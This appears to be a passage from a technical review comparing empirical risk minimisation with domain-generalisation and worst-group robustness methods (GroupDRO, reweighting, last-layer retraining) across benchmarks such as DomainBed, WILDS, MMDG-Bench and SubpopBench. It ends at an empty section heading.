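Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that their result "does not refute prior work", since some competing methods might beat ERM given the same improvements in network and tuning. They found only that a substantial improvement over ERM was hard to get on these datasets, and they don't claim that the methods they tested could never beat it. In the published version, they also call their negative claims "fundamentally limited". A statement such as "this method does not beat ERM" can be checked only for a particular setting, and readers have to decide whether that setting is relevant to them.

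Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about the setting. There is no obvious reason why a network trained on photographs and other styles should be able to classify cartoons, so ERM might already be close to the best achievable result, or every method might be equally far from it. The tasks are also somewhat artificial, since someone who wanted to classify cartoons would most likely collect and label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as more realistic tests.

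DomainBed has nevertheless stayed in use. By October 2024 the code repository, Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020), listed 32 algorithms and 11 datasets. One of the added algorithms was ERM++, an improved version of the baseline. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still follows the DomainBed protocol with training-domain validation, on the five datasets that do not come from MNIST. Other papers have changed the protocol. *Moment Alignment* tries five combinations of hyperparameters instead of 20 to save time, and *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) keeps the 20 but uses oracle selection. DomainBed results from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

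## Has the result held on later benchmarks and other kinds of data?

The result has mostly held. Researchers have repeated DomainBed's comparison on satellite images, hospital records, tables, phone sensors and video with sound, and alternative objectives still rarely beat ERM across a whole benchmark. There are two notable exceptions. On subpopulation shifts, several methods beat ERM by about ten points or more. In a 2026 benchmark of combined inputs, such as video with sound, some specialised methods lead ERM by more than the paper's summary suggests. There are few comparisons for graphs, text and large language models.

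### Shifts from real applications

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had asked for more realistic tests than recognising cartoons. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, or reviews by new customers. They trained models with ERM, CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO. The performance measure varies by dataset, but higher is always better.

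| Dataset | Data | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | camera-trap photographs | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue slides | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | microscope images of cells | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | molecules, as graphs | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | photographs of wheat fields | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
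| CivilComments | online comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | satellite images, land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | satellite images, wealth | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | product reviews | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | computer code | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Outside CivilComments, the three methods lost to ERM in 24 of 25 comparisons. The exception was CORAL, which beat ERM by 1.8 points on the camera-trap photographs. Many of the losses are small, and Camelyon17 is too noisy to rank the methods (ERM's standard deviation between runs was 6.4 points and CORAL's was 7.7). But IRM scored only 8.2% on the cell images, compared with 29.9% for ERM. A loss that large probably means the search did not include a penalty weight near zero.

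CivilComments tests how well models detect toxic comments, scored by worst-group accuracy. GroupDRO gained 14 points over ERM by giving more weight to a minority domain. CORAL and IRM gained about ten, but Koh, Sagawa and colleagues attribute those gains to their code, which sampled minority examples more often than they occur in the data. The CORAL and IRM penalties may have contributed nothing. Even GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy of 70.0% is far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2% over all comments.

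The models in *WILDS* were chosen using validation data from additional domains, such as camera traps that appear in neither the training nor the test set. Unlike in DomainBed, validating on new domains worked as well as validating on familiar ones, or better. One possible reason is the number of domains. The iWildCam dataset in WILDS has 243 camera traps for training, while the PACS dataset in DomainBed has only four styles in total, which look very different from each other.

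### Hospital data and simulated shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested ERM and seven alternatives on two medical problems. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The first problem was to predict deaths in hospital from two days of intensive-care records, training on three regions of the United States and testing on the South. ERM scored 0.879, while a model trained on southern patients scored 0.852. The shift to the South was evidently very small, and Zhang and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about the methods from this problem. They did find that increasing the weight on the invariance penalties made results worse on it.

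The second problem involved a real shift, with models trained on two American collections of chest X-rays and tested on a third from a hospital outside the United States. With training-domain validation and eight diagnoses to predict, ERM scored 0.862 and no other method scored above 0.857. A model trained on X-rays from that hospital reached 0.894, so there was room to improve on ERM. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's scores had a standard deviation of 0.053 across runs.

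Zhang and colleagues then added artificial shifts to the intensive-care data. In one, they gave the model an extra feature, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. The copy was right for only 10% of test patients, and they varied its reliability in the three training regions. IGA, which penalises differences between the domains' gradients, was the best rival in two of the three cases.

| Reliability of the extra feature in training | ERM | Best rival |
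|---|---|---|
| 100%, 90%, 80% | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) |
| 80%, 70%, 60% | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) |
| 60%, 50%, 40% | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) |

Robustness methods can therefore beat ERM, but only when the spurious correlation is extreme, and even then the winning method does worse than guessing. Deleting the extra feature would have brought ERM back to about 0.88.

Changing the selection rule improved results more than changing the training method. Zhang and colleagues also chose models using a separate validation domain in which the extra feature matched the label half the time. In the most extreme case, this raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678, while IRM, now the best of the other methods, reached 0.733. This is encouraging for anyone who can obtain such a domain, though the experimenters had deliberately placed theirs between the training and test conditions.

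Results from a second simulated shift support IRM's assumption about the diversity of the training domains. Zhang and colleagues added noise that depended on the outcome and varied in amount between regions. When they doubled the spacing between the training regions, ERM rose from 0.388 to 0.556, while RVP, a variant of VREx that penalises the standard deviation of the risks, rose from 0.418 to 0.655. In a third experiment, they removed patients so that gender predicted the outcome in training but not in the same way at test time. No method was both fairer to the two genders and more accurate than ERM.

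A better selection rule does not always make ERM perform well under shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines "provenance shift", in which examples come from several sources and the link between source and label changes while the overall share of each source and each label stays the same. ERM learned the shortcut early in training. Its worst-group accuracy under shift did not come close to its worst-group accuracy on familiar data at any checkpoint, so even oracle selection had no good model to pick.

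### Training on data that stay with their owners

In federated learning, "clients" such as hospitals or phones each train a copy of the model on their own data and send only the parameters to a server, which averages them. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, compared 14 methods in this setting on seven datasets, with 100 clients. Some were ordinary domain-generalisation methods run on each client, and four were designed for the federated problem.

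ERM was again hard to beat. On PACS, with clients that each held mostly one domain, ERM scored 96%, GroupDRO and the best purpose-built method 95%, and IRM and CORAL 86%. Fish, which favours updates on which the domains' gradients agree, scored 35%. On iWildCam under the same conditions, ERM scored 25% and the four purpose-built methods between 14% and 25%. This is partly because methods such as CORAL compare domains, which they can't do on a client that holds only one.

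The exceptions were the two datasets with subpopulation shift. With all the data in one place, IRM scored 89% on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where ERM scored 77%. On CivilComments, Fish scored 67% and ERM 54%. The gaps were wider in the federated setting, where CORAL beat ERM by 78% to 52% on CelebA and MMD beat it by 61% to 35% on CivilComments. In Bai and colleagues' federated results on CelebA, FedDG beat ERM by one point and eight other methods beat FedDG, yet they write that only FedDG beat ERM.

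### Video, sound and other combined inputs

The largest recent test of this kind is MMDG-Bench, which Dong, Li and colleagues presented in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026). They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight methods designed for models that take several kinds of input at once. Papers proposing such methods had reported steady gains, but they used different datasets and procedures, much as image classification papers did before DomainBed.

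The eight methods mostly address a problem that arises only when a model combines several inputs. One input, often the video, can dominate training while the others contribute little. RNA-Net evens out the size of the features from each input. SimMMDG separates information the inputs share from information specific to each. MOOSA adds training tasks that need no labels, such as reconstructing the features of one input from another. MBCD switches inputs off at random during training and has the network learn from a running average of its own weights. JAT is the most similar of the eight to DANN.

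Dong and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks. In action recognition, the models identify what someone is doing in one of three kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens), or what a human, an animal or a cartoon character is doing (HAC). In fault diagnosis, they detect faults in a motor from its vibration and sound when it runs at a speed absent from the training data. In sentiment analysis, they predict from video, sound and text whether a speaker's opinion is positive, across datasets in different languages. For each method and dataset, Dong and colleagues tried the default hyperparameters and ten random combinations, chose the one that did best on validation data from the training domains, and averaged its results over three random seeds.

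The table shows average accuracies in per cent. The inputs for the first two columns are video and sound. The last row shows a model trained on the target domain itself.

| Method | EPIC-Kitchens | HAC | Motor faults | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.78 | 68.93 | 69.90 | 65.63 |
| RNA-Net | 59.37 | 68.75 | 70.23 | 65.89 |
| SimMMDG | 63.44 | 70.81 | 73.83 | 64.68 |
| MOOSA | 63.76 | 70.95 | 78.23 | 66.60 |
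| CMRF | 63.62 | 69.35 | 74.94 | 66.48 |
| NEL | 61.31 | 67.94 | 70.55 | 59.98 |
| JAT | 62.98 | 69.75 | 70.88 | 66.14 |
| MBCD | 64.87 | 70.17 | 69.14 | 62.34 |
| GMP | 62.63 | 68.72 | 77.47 | 62.35 |
| Trained on target | 71.05 | 92.81 | 99.87 | 75.22 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer "only marginal improvements" over ERM. That fits the sentiment results, where the best method leads by 0.97 points. It is defensible for HAC, where MOOSA leads by 2.02 points and the standard deviations between seeds are 1.26 for MOOSA and 1.59 for ERM. But the leads of 5.09 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 8.33 on motor faults seem too large to call marginal. On EPIC-Kitchens, MBCD closes 45% of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the target kitchen.

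The leads over ERM do not depend on picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test results, which overstates their performance. Dong and colleagues ran EPIC-Kitchens and HAC with four combinations of video, sound and optical flow (a record of how each part of the picture moves). With the other two tasks, that makes ten settings. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten, and MOOSA's lead averaged 3.5 points. ERM won nine of its 80 comparisons with rival methods, four of them on sentiment. The settings overlap heavily, so these are far from 80 independent trials, but ERM did not tie with its rivals here as it had in DomainBed.

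A smaller experiment with different backbones better supports the word "marginal". The main results use convolutional networks for video and sound. When Dong and colleagues replaced these with transformers and reran five of the methods, MBCD's lead over ERM on EPIC-Kitchens shrank from 5.09 points to 0.69. The largest lead on HAC was 1.50 points, for JAT. MOOSA, the most dependable method in the main results, did worse than ERM on both datasets. ERM's accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens also fell, from 59.78% to 56.01%, so an improvement in ERM does not explain the smaller gap. The specialised methods seem to suit particular networks, so someone using a different one could not count on the gain.

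A method's rank on one task was also a poor guide to its rank on another. MBCD came first of nine on EPIC-Kitchens, last on motor faults and second to last on sentiment. GMP, which adjusts the gradients of the different inputs so that they conflict less, came sixth on EPIC-Kitchens, second on motor faults and seventh on sentiment. Damaging the inputs changed the ranking too. Blurring the video in HAC lowered every method's score by between 8 and 13 points, and SimMMDG dropped from second place to seventh.

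The gains also probably don't come from learning what domains have in common. In another experiment, the models were trained on a single kitchen, so there were no differences between domains to exploit. MBCD still beat ERM, by 57.00% to 51.25%, and the other seven methods also beat ERM. The gains more likely come from better use of the combined inputs, which would help with or without a shift.

None of the methods came close to the best achievable score on HAC. CLIP, a 2021 model pretrained on captioned images from the web, scored 91.08% without any training on the benchmark, about 20 points above MOOSA. But on EPIC-Kitchens, the best pretrained model that Dong and colleagues tested without training on the benchmark scored only 39.71%, far below ERM. Broad pretraining helped a lot when the shift was in visual style, but it did not replace training on close-up footage of kitchen work.

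### Motion sensors in phones

The most exhaustive comparison so far is on using a phone's motion sensors to tell whether its owner is walking, running or climbing stairs. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, from September 2026, Napoli and Borin ran 410,400 experiments, covering every combination of 13 training objectives, including ERM, four networks, five ways of setting the initial weights and four variants of the architecture. They tested on either a held-out dataset, out of six, or a held-out position on the body, such as the shin or the upper arm.

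On new datasets, no alternative objective did significantly better than ERM, and several did significantly worse. The best method was ERM++, which keeps ERM's objective and improves the training procedure, for example by averaging the model's parameters over time. Its gain of 0.8 points was not statistically significant. On new body positions, no objective differed significantly from ERM.

The same test detected gains of one to two points from other changes, which suggests that this null result isn't simply due to a weak test. TF-C, a form of pretraining that matches two views of the signal, gained a significant 1.9 points on new body positions. DDG, a module that lets the network adjust its filters to each input, gained a significant 1.4 points on new datasets. Both used ERM's objective.

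Napoli and Borin also looked at every hyperparameter setting they had tried, not just the selected ones. On new datasets, each of the 12 alternatives beat plain ERM in fewer than half of its runs. VREx beat ERM in only 21% of its runs and averaged seven points below it, so a careless choice of settings would have hurt performance. The alternatives compared better with ERM on new body positions, where Fish beat it in 62% of runs and averaged 1.4 points above it.

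Combining changes helped more than any single change. ERM++ with DDG scored 70.5% on new datasets, 2.9 points above plain ERM. Adding a second kind of pretraining to that pair gave a gain of 4.9 points on new body positions. Napoli and Borin chose each combination's hyperparameters without looking at test data, but they ranked the 260 combinations by test accuracy, so luck probably inflated the winners' margins somewhat. All ten of the best combinations on new datasets include DDG, and six use ERM or ERM++ as the objective. The benefit also depended on the network. DDG alone added 5.7 points to a transformer's score on new datasets, several times its average effect.

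### Tables

Much of the data that companies and governments use comes in tables, and people usually model it with ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost and LightGBM. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. The test data came from a different setting than the training data, such as another region or type of school. They ran 100 hyperparameter trials for each method and selected among them using data from the same distribution as the training data.

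No method consistently beat the tree ensembles. Some robustness methods shrank the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but only by lowering in-distribution accuracy. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on familiar data and stays at 70% on new data has halved its gap without getting better on new data. Reporting only the gap would make this look like progress.

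The tree ensembles also minimise average loss, but comparing them with the robustness methods does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The robustness methods ran on neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data even without a shift, so a method that loses to XGBoost may be losing because of its network. Comparing neural networks with each other is more informative. As a group, those trained with robustness methods had lower in-distribution accuracy than those trained with plain ERM, and no better accuracy under shift.

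Across all models and tasks, higher in-distribution accuracy tended to go with higher out-of-distribution accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. The size of the drop from in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with how much the share of positive labels had changed. Methods designed for that kind of change did not remove the drop, and often lowered accuracy on both kinds of data.

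A 2026 result suggests that improvements on tabular data might come from changing the model family. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared LightGBM with an additive model, which sums smooth functions of single features and pairs of features. They removed regions of the training data from 40 regression datasets and tested the models in those regions. The additive model's performance dropped less than LightGBM's. The result leaves open whether a different training objective would help.

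The other result does concern the objective. *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) proposes EmBER and reports that it performed best overall in five experiments against ERM, IRM, VREx and one other method. EmBER had a substantial lead over ERM in telling quasars from stars and in classifying microbiome samples. Its lead over VREx on the microbiome data was not substantial, so VREx appears to have beaten ERM there too. EmBER's inventors ran these experiments themselves, and the method still needs an independent test like the one in DomainBed that erased RSC's lead.

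### Graphs, time series and text

The evidence is thinner for other kinds of data, partly because several benchmarks set out to answer different questions.

On the molecular graphs in *WILDS*, ERM clearly beats the robustness methods. *GOOD* (2022) tests ten methods on 11 graph datasets and separates covariate shift from concept shift, where the relation between input and label changes. A method's ranking can depend on the type of shift. DIR, which looks for the part of a graph that determines its label, did well on one set of molecules under concept shift but failed on the same set under covariate shift, a difference that an average over both would have hidden.

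*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) adapts existing methods to ten time-series benchmarks, including brain recordings and signals from wearable devices. It reports large room for improvement in both ERM and the alternatives. The phone and intensive-care experiments also use time series and now give a more detailed picture, but only of two applications.

Few of the many text benchmarks compare training objectives. *GLUE-X* (2022) tests 21 pretrained language models on eight tasks and finds large drops in performance on unfamiliar data. Its results can help a user choose a pretrained model, but they give little guidance on how to train it afterwards. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that the shifts in earlier text experiments were often too mild to test robustness properly. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks. Each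 has one large dataset for training and three others for testing, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). If Yuan and colleagues are right, some of the ties between robustness methods and ERM on text may be due to easy tests.

The text datasets in *WILDS* are therefore the main direct evidence. The three alternatives to empirical risk minimisation did slightly worse than it on product reviews and clearly better on comments. Comparisons on large language models are even rarer. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested seven standard remedies on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The remedies changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, compared with a gap of 8.4 points.

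## Do methods that target the worst-served group beat ERM?

Methods that target the worst-served group usually beat ERM if the training data contain a strong spurious correlation or a rare class and at least part of the data has group labels. The comparison favours these methods because it measures worst-group accuracy, while ERM minimises average loss. But the size of the gain depends heavily on how well ERM is tuned, and simple fixes, such as discarding most of the examples from large groups, often work about as well as specialised training objectives.

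### The tasks and their groups

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In each, an attribute correlates with the label, and every combination of attribute and label forms a group. In Waterbirds, the label is the kind of bird and the attribute is the background. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the label is whether the person has blond hair and the attribute is gender.

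| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Blond woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond man | 1,387 |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which swaps "land" and "water" in the names of the Waterbirds groups. The table therefore uses the names from Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset. In CelebA, only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so gender helps to predict the label.

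In a third dataset, MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The second sentence contradicts the first in 76% of pairs where it contains a negation word such as "never", compared with 30% of other pairs, so the presence of a negation word serves as the attribute. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

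### GroupDRO works when the model cannot fit everything

Sagawa and colleagues first trained ERM and GroupDRO models to convergence with the usual settings. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, including the smallest group. A model with zero loss on every example already minimises both the average and the worst-group loss, so GroupDRO cannot improve on it. The errors on rare groups appeared only on new data.

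They then used two methods to keep the models from fitting the training data perfectly. One was an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, at 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs (passes through the data). The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | GroupDRO | CelebA: ERM | GroupDRO | MultiNLI: ERM | GroupDRO |
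|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Best settings for each | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

When a model cannot fit every training example, its errors under ERM are mostly in the smallest group, because errors there add little to the average loss. With early stopping on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on the training images was 7.1% for ERM and 74.2% for GroupDRO.

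The two middle rows exaggerate GroupDRO's advantage because their settings suit GroupDRO and hurt ERM. The last row is fairer because it gives each method the best settings from a wider search. There, GroupDRO still leads by about 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, though its average accuracy is 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. Part of the lead on Waterbirds comes from an adjustment that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. Accuracy on small groups tends to be lower on new data than in training, and the extra term makes GroupDRO give these groups more weight. With the strong L2 penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

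### Balancing the data does almost as well

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether such unequal groups require a special objective. They tried two ways of balancing the groups. Subsampling deletes examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from each group equally often. They also tested reweighting by class, which needs no group labels in training, and Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT briefly trains an ERM model, then trains a second model on data in which the examples the first model misclassified are repeated many times.

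The experimenters tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for every method and ran each combination five times. They chose the final model and the epoch at which to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
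| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

ERM's worst-group accuracy in the table is 85.5% on Waterbirds, up from 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' results, and 79.7% on CelebA, up from 47.8%. The new search also covered batch size and learning rate, which seems to have been enough to shrink GroupDRO's lead on Waterbirds from 28 points to less than two. On MultiNLI, however, ERM barely improved, and GroupDRO kept its ten-point lead.

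Subsampling had the highest score on Waterbirds even though it keeps only 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. It was also about seven times faster per epoch than GroupDRO. Either these tasks need very few examples once the groups are the same size, or the other methods make poor use of the additional data.

MultiNLI is the exception, with GroupDRO beating the best balancing method by 8.4 points. Only about 7% of the training pairs have a negation word, so a model still has to learn a good deal about language to do well on the rest. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too blunt for such a mild correlation, because subsampling discards about 96% of the pairs to remove it. GroupDRO can give the rare groups more weight without discarding any pairs.

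### Retraining only the last layer

ERM models may learn what they need about the birds but still rely on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training ERM models on Waterbirds and then testing them on birds against a plain grey background. A model trained on data with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When the correlation in training was perfect, so that no waterbird appeared on land, the two figures were 38.4% and 94%. A model trained only on grey backgrounds did only slightly better on them, at 95.5%.

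Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from this result. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the features into a prediction.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers from every group.

The small set comes from the validation data. A penalty in the logistic regression discourages reliance on irrelevant features, and its strength is the only setting to tune. Worst-group accuracies were as follows.

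| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| ERM with a retrained last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Retraining one layer (DFR) gains between 9 and 41 points over ERM and roughly matches GroupDRO, even though GroupDRO needs a group label for every training example. However, DFR uses more information than the ERM baseline, since it trains on validation data with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly every method in this field already needs such data for tuning, and that anyone who has it should also train on it. This is reasonable advice, but part of the gain over ERM comes from extra data rather than from a better way of using the same data.

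If GroupDRO's advantage came from better features, a GroupDRO model should still beat an ERM model after the last layer of each is retrained. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while GroupDRO went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no group method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. GroupDRO's benefit therefore seems to come mostly from how the last layer weights the features.

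The features ERM learns have limits. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. They could not use the network's features to distinguish cars from trucks well when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, but they could when the correlation was 99%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

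### Why reweighting can wear off

GroupDRO and reweighting both give some training examples more weight in the loss. In a network that can fit all its training data, the extra weight may have no lasting effect, and a case with two data points shows why.

Put a negative example at $x = 0$ and a positive one at $x = 2$. A logistic model computes the score $wx + b$ and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero, so its decision boundary is at $x = -b/w$. Give the positive example $q$ times the weight of the negative one. The loss is then

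$$\log\left(1 + e^{b}\right) + q \log\left(1 + e^{-(2w+b)}\right)$$

Once the model fits both examples confidently, this is very nearly $e^{b} + q\,e^{-(2w+b)}$. For a given $w$, the value of $b$ that minimises it is $-w + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln q$, which puts the boundary at

$$x = 1 - \frac{\ln q}{2w}$$

With equal weights ($q = 1$), the boundary is at 1, halfway between the examples. With $q = 100$, it is at 0.77 when $w = 10$, so the model labels more of the line positive, which is the purpose of the weighting. But when $w = 100$, the boundary is at 0.98. Once both examples are on the correct side, a larger $w$ always lowers the loss, so $w$ keeps growing during training. If training goes on long enough, the boundary approaches the halfway point whatever the examples' weights.

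Early stopping ends training while $w$ is still small, and an L2 penalty keeps $w$ from growing without limit, so either can preserve the effect of the weights. Deleting an example differs from giving it a small weight. If a second negative example is added at $x = 1$, the boundary tends towards 1.5 however little weight that example has, but returns to 1 if the example is deleted.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in real networks. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights clearly influenced the networks early in training, but after 1,000 epochs, the share of test images that a network labelled "dog" had no clear relation to its weights. An L2 penalty restored some of the influence. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during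 training but doesn't limit the size of its parameters, did not. Subsampling one class also had a lasting effect.

The weights can take a long time to lose their influence. The language model BERT is usually trained on a new task for three or four epochs, but Byrd and Lipton found that under extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Reweighting may therefore still help when training lasts the usual time.

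Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear classifier trained with fixed example weights converges to the same boundary as ERM on data it can separate. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, as GroupDRO's do, provided the weights eventually settle at positive values.

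Their argument is simplest for linear regression. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the size of the multiples. When there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one solution that these steps can reach fits every example. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at that solution. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model and six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, reweighting and GroupDRO all arrived at the same parameters. A small L2 penalty did not change this, but one large enough to stop the model from fitting the training data did.

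For very wide neural networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that the predictions also converge to ERM's. If an L2 penalty still lets the training loss fall below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. These theorems assume very long training, and they acknowledge that some methods beat ERM on easy tasks with early stopping. The paper's title is therefore broader than its results.

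When Idrissi and colleagues allowed neither early stopping nor a strong L2 penalty, average worst-group accuracy on the four datasets above fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for GroupDRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling.

The theory does not explain every result. With the usual settings on Waterbirds, GroupDRO led ERM by 17 points although both fitted the training data perfectly. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside many image networks, may be part of the reason. Byrd and Lipton found that class weights still affected residual networks after 1,000 epochs, unless they removed batch normalisation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of network showed no gain from GroupDRO on CelebA under the usual settings.

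### Which kinds of shift respond?

Waterbirds and CelebA both have strong spurious correlations, so the gains on them may not extend to other subpopulation shifts. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a benchmark called SubpopBench, comparing 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The study trained over 10,000 models and tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method.

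They also separated the features from the final classifier, balancing the data while training one and using ordinary ERM for the other. The last two columns show the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Shift | What differs between training and test | Balanced classifier | Balanced features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label only in training | +8.1 | −0.3 |
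| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare in training | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are rare in training | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes are absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier helps a lot with the first two kinds of shift and not at all with the others. Yang and colleagues take the gain of 1.1 points under attribute imbalance as evidence that ERM's features are good enough only for certain shifts, but so small a gain is weak support for that claim. The failure under attribute generalisation is more important, because that shift is the closest of the four to domain generalisation, where ERM has been hardest to beat.

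The main results come from a setting with no group labels in the training or validation data. Methods that need groups use classes instead, so GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst class. Average worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 64.5% for GroupDRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. Learning from Failure, which trains one biased model to correct another, averaged only 52.9%.

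Last-layer retraining's lead over ERM comes entirely from four datasets. It gained 34 points over ERM on CheXpert (chest X-rays), 20 on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 11 on CXRMultisite, a set of X-rays from more than one source. All four have a rare class, and three have a spurious correlation. On the other eight, it averaged about 0.6 points below ERM.

Rankings also change between datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared another set of SubpopBench scores and found that last-layer retraining ranked best on Waterbirds but second-worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied settings. It ranked first on both datasets in the scores without group labels. Such disagreements raise doubts about what the benchmarks measure.

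A model with higher worst-group accuracy can also do worse on other measures. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct. In a medical setting, a model that finds more of the sick patients in a neglected group could also raise more false alarms.

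### What missing group labels cost

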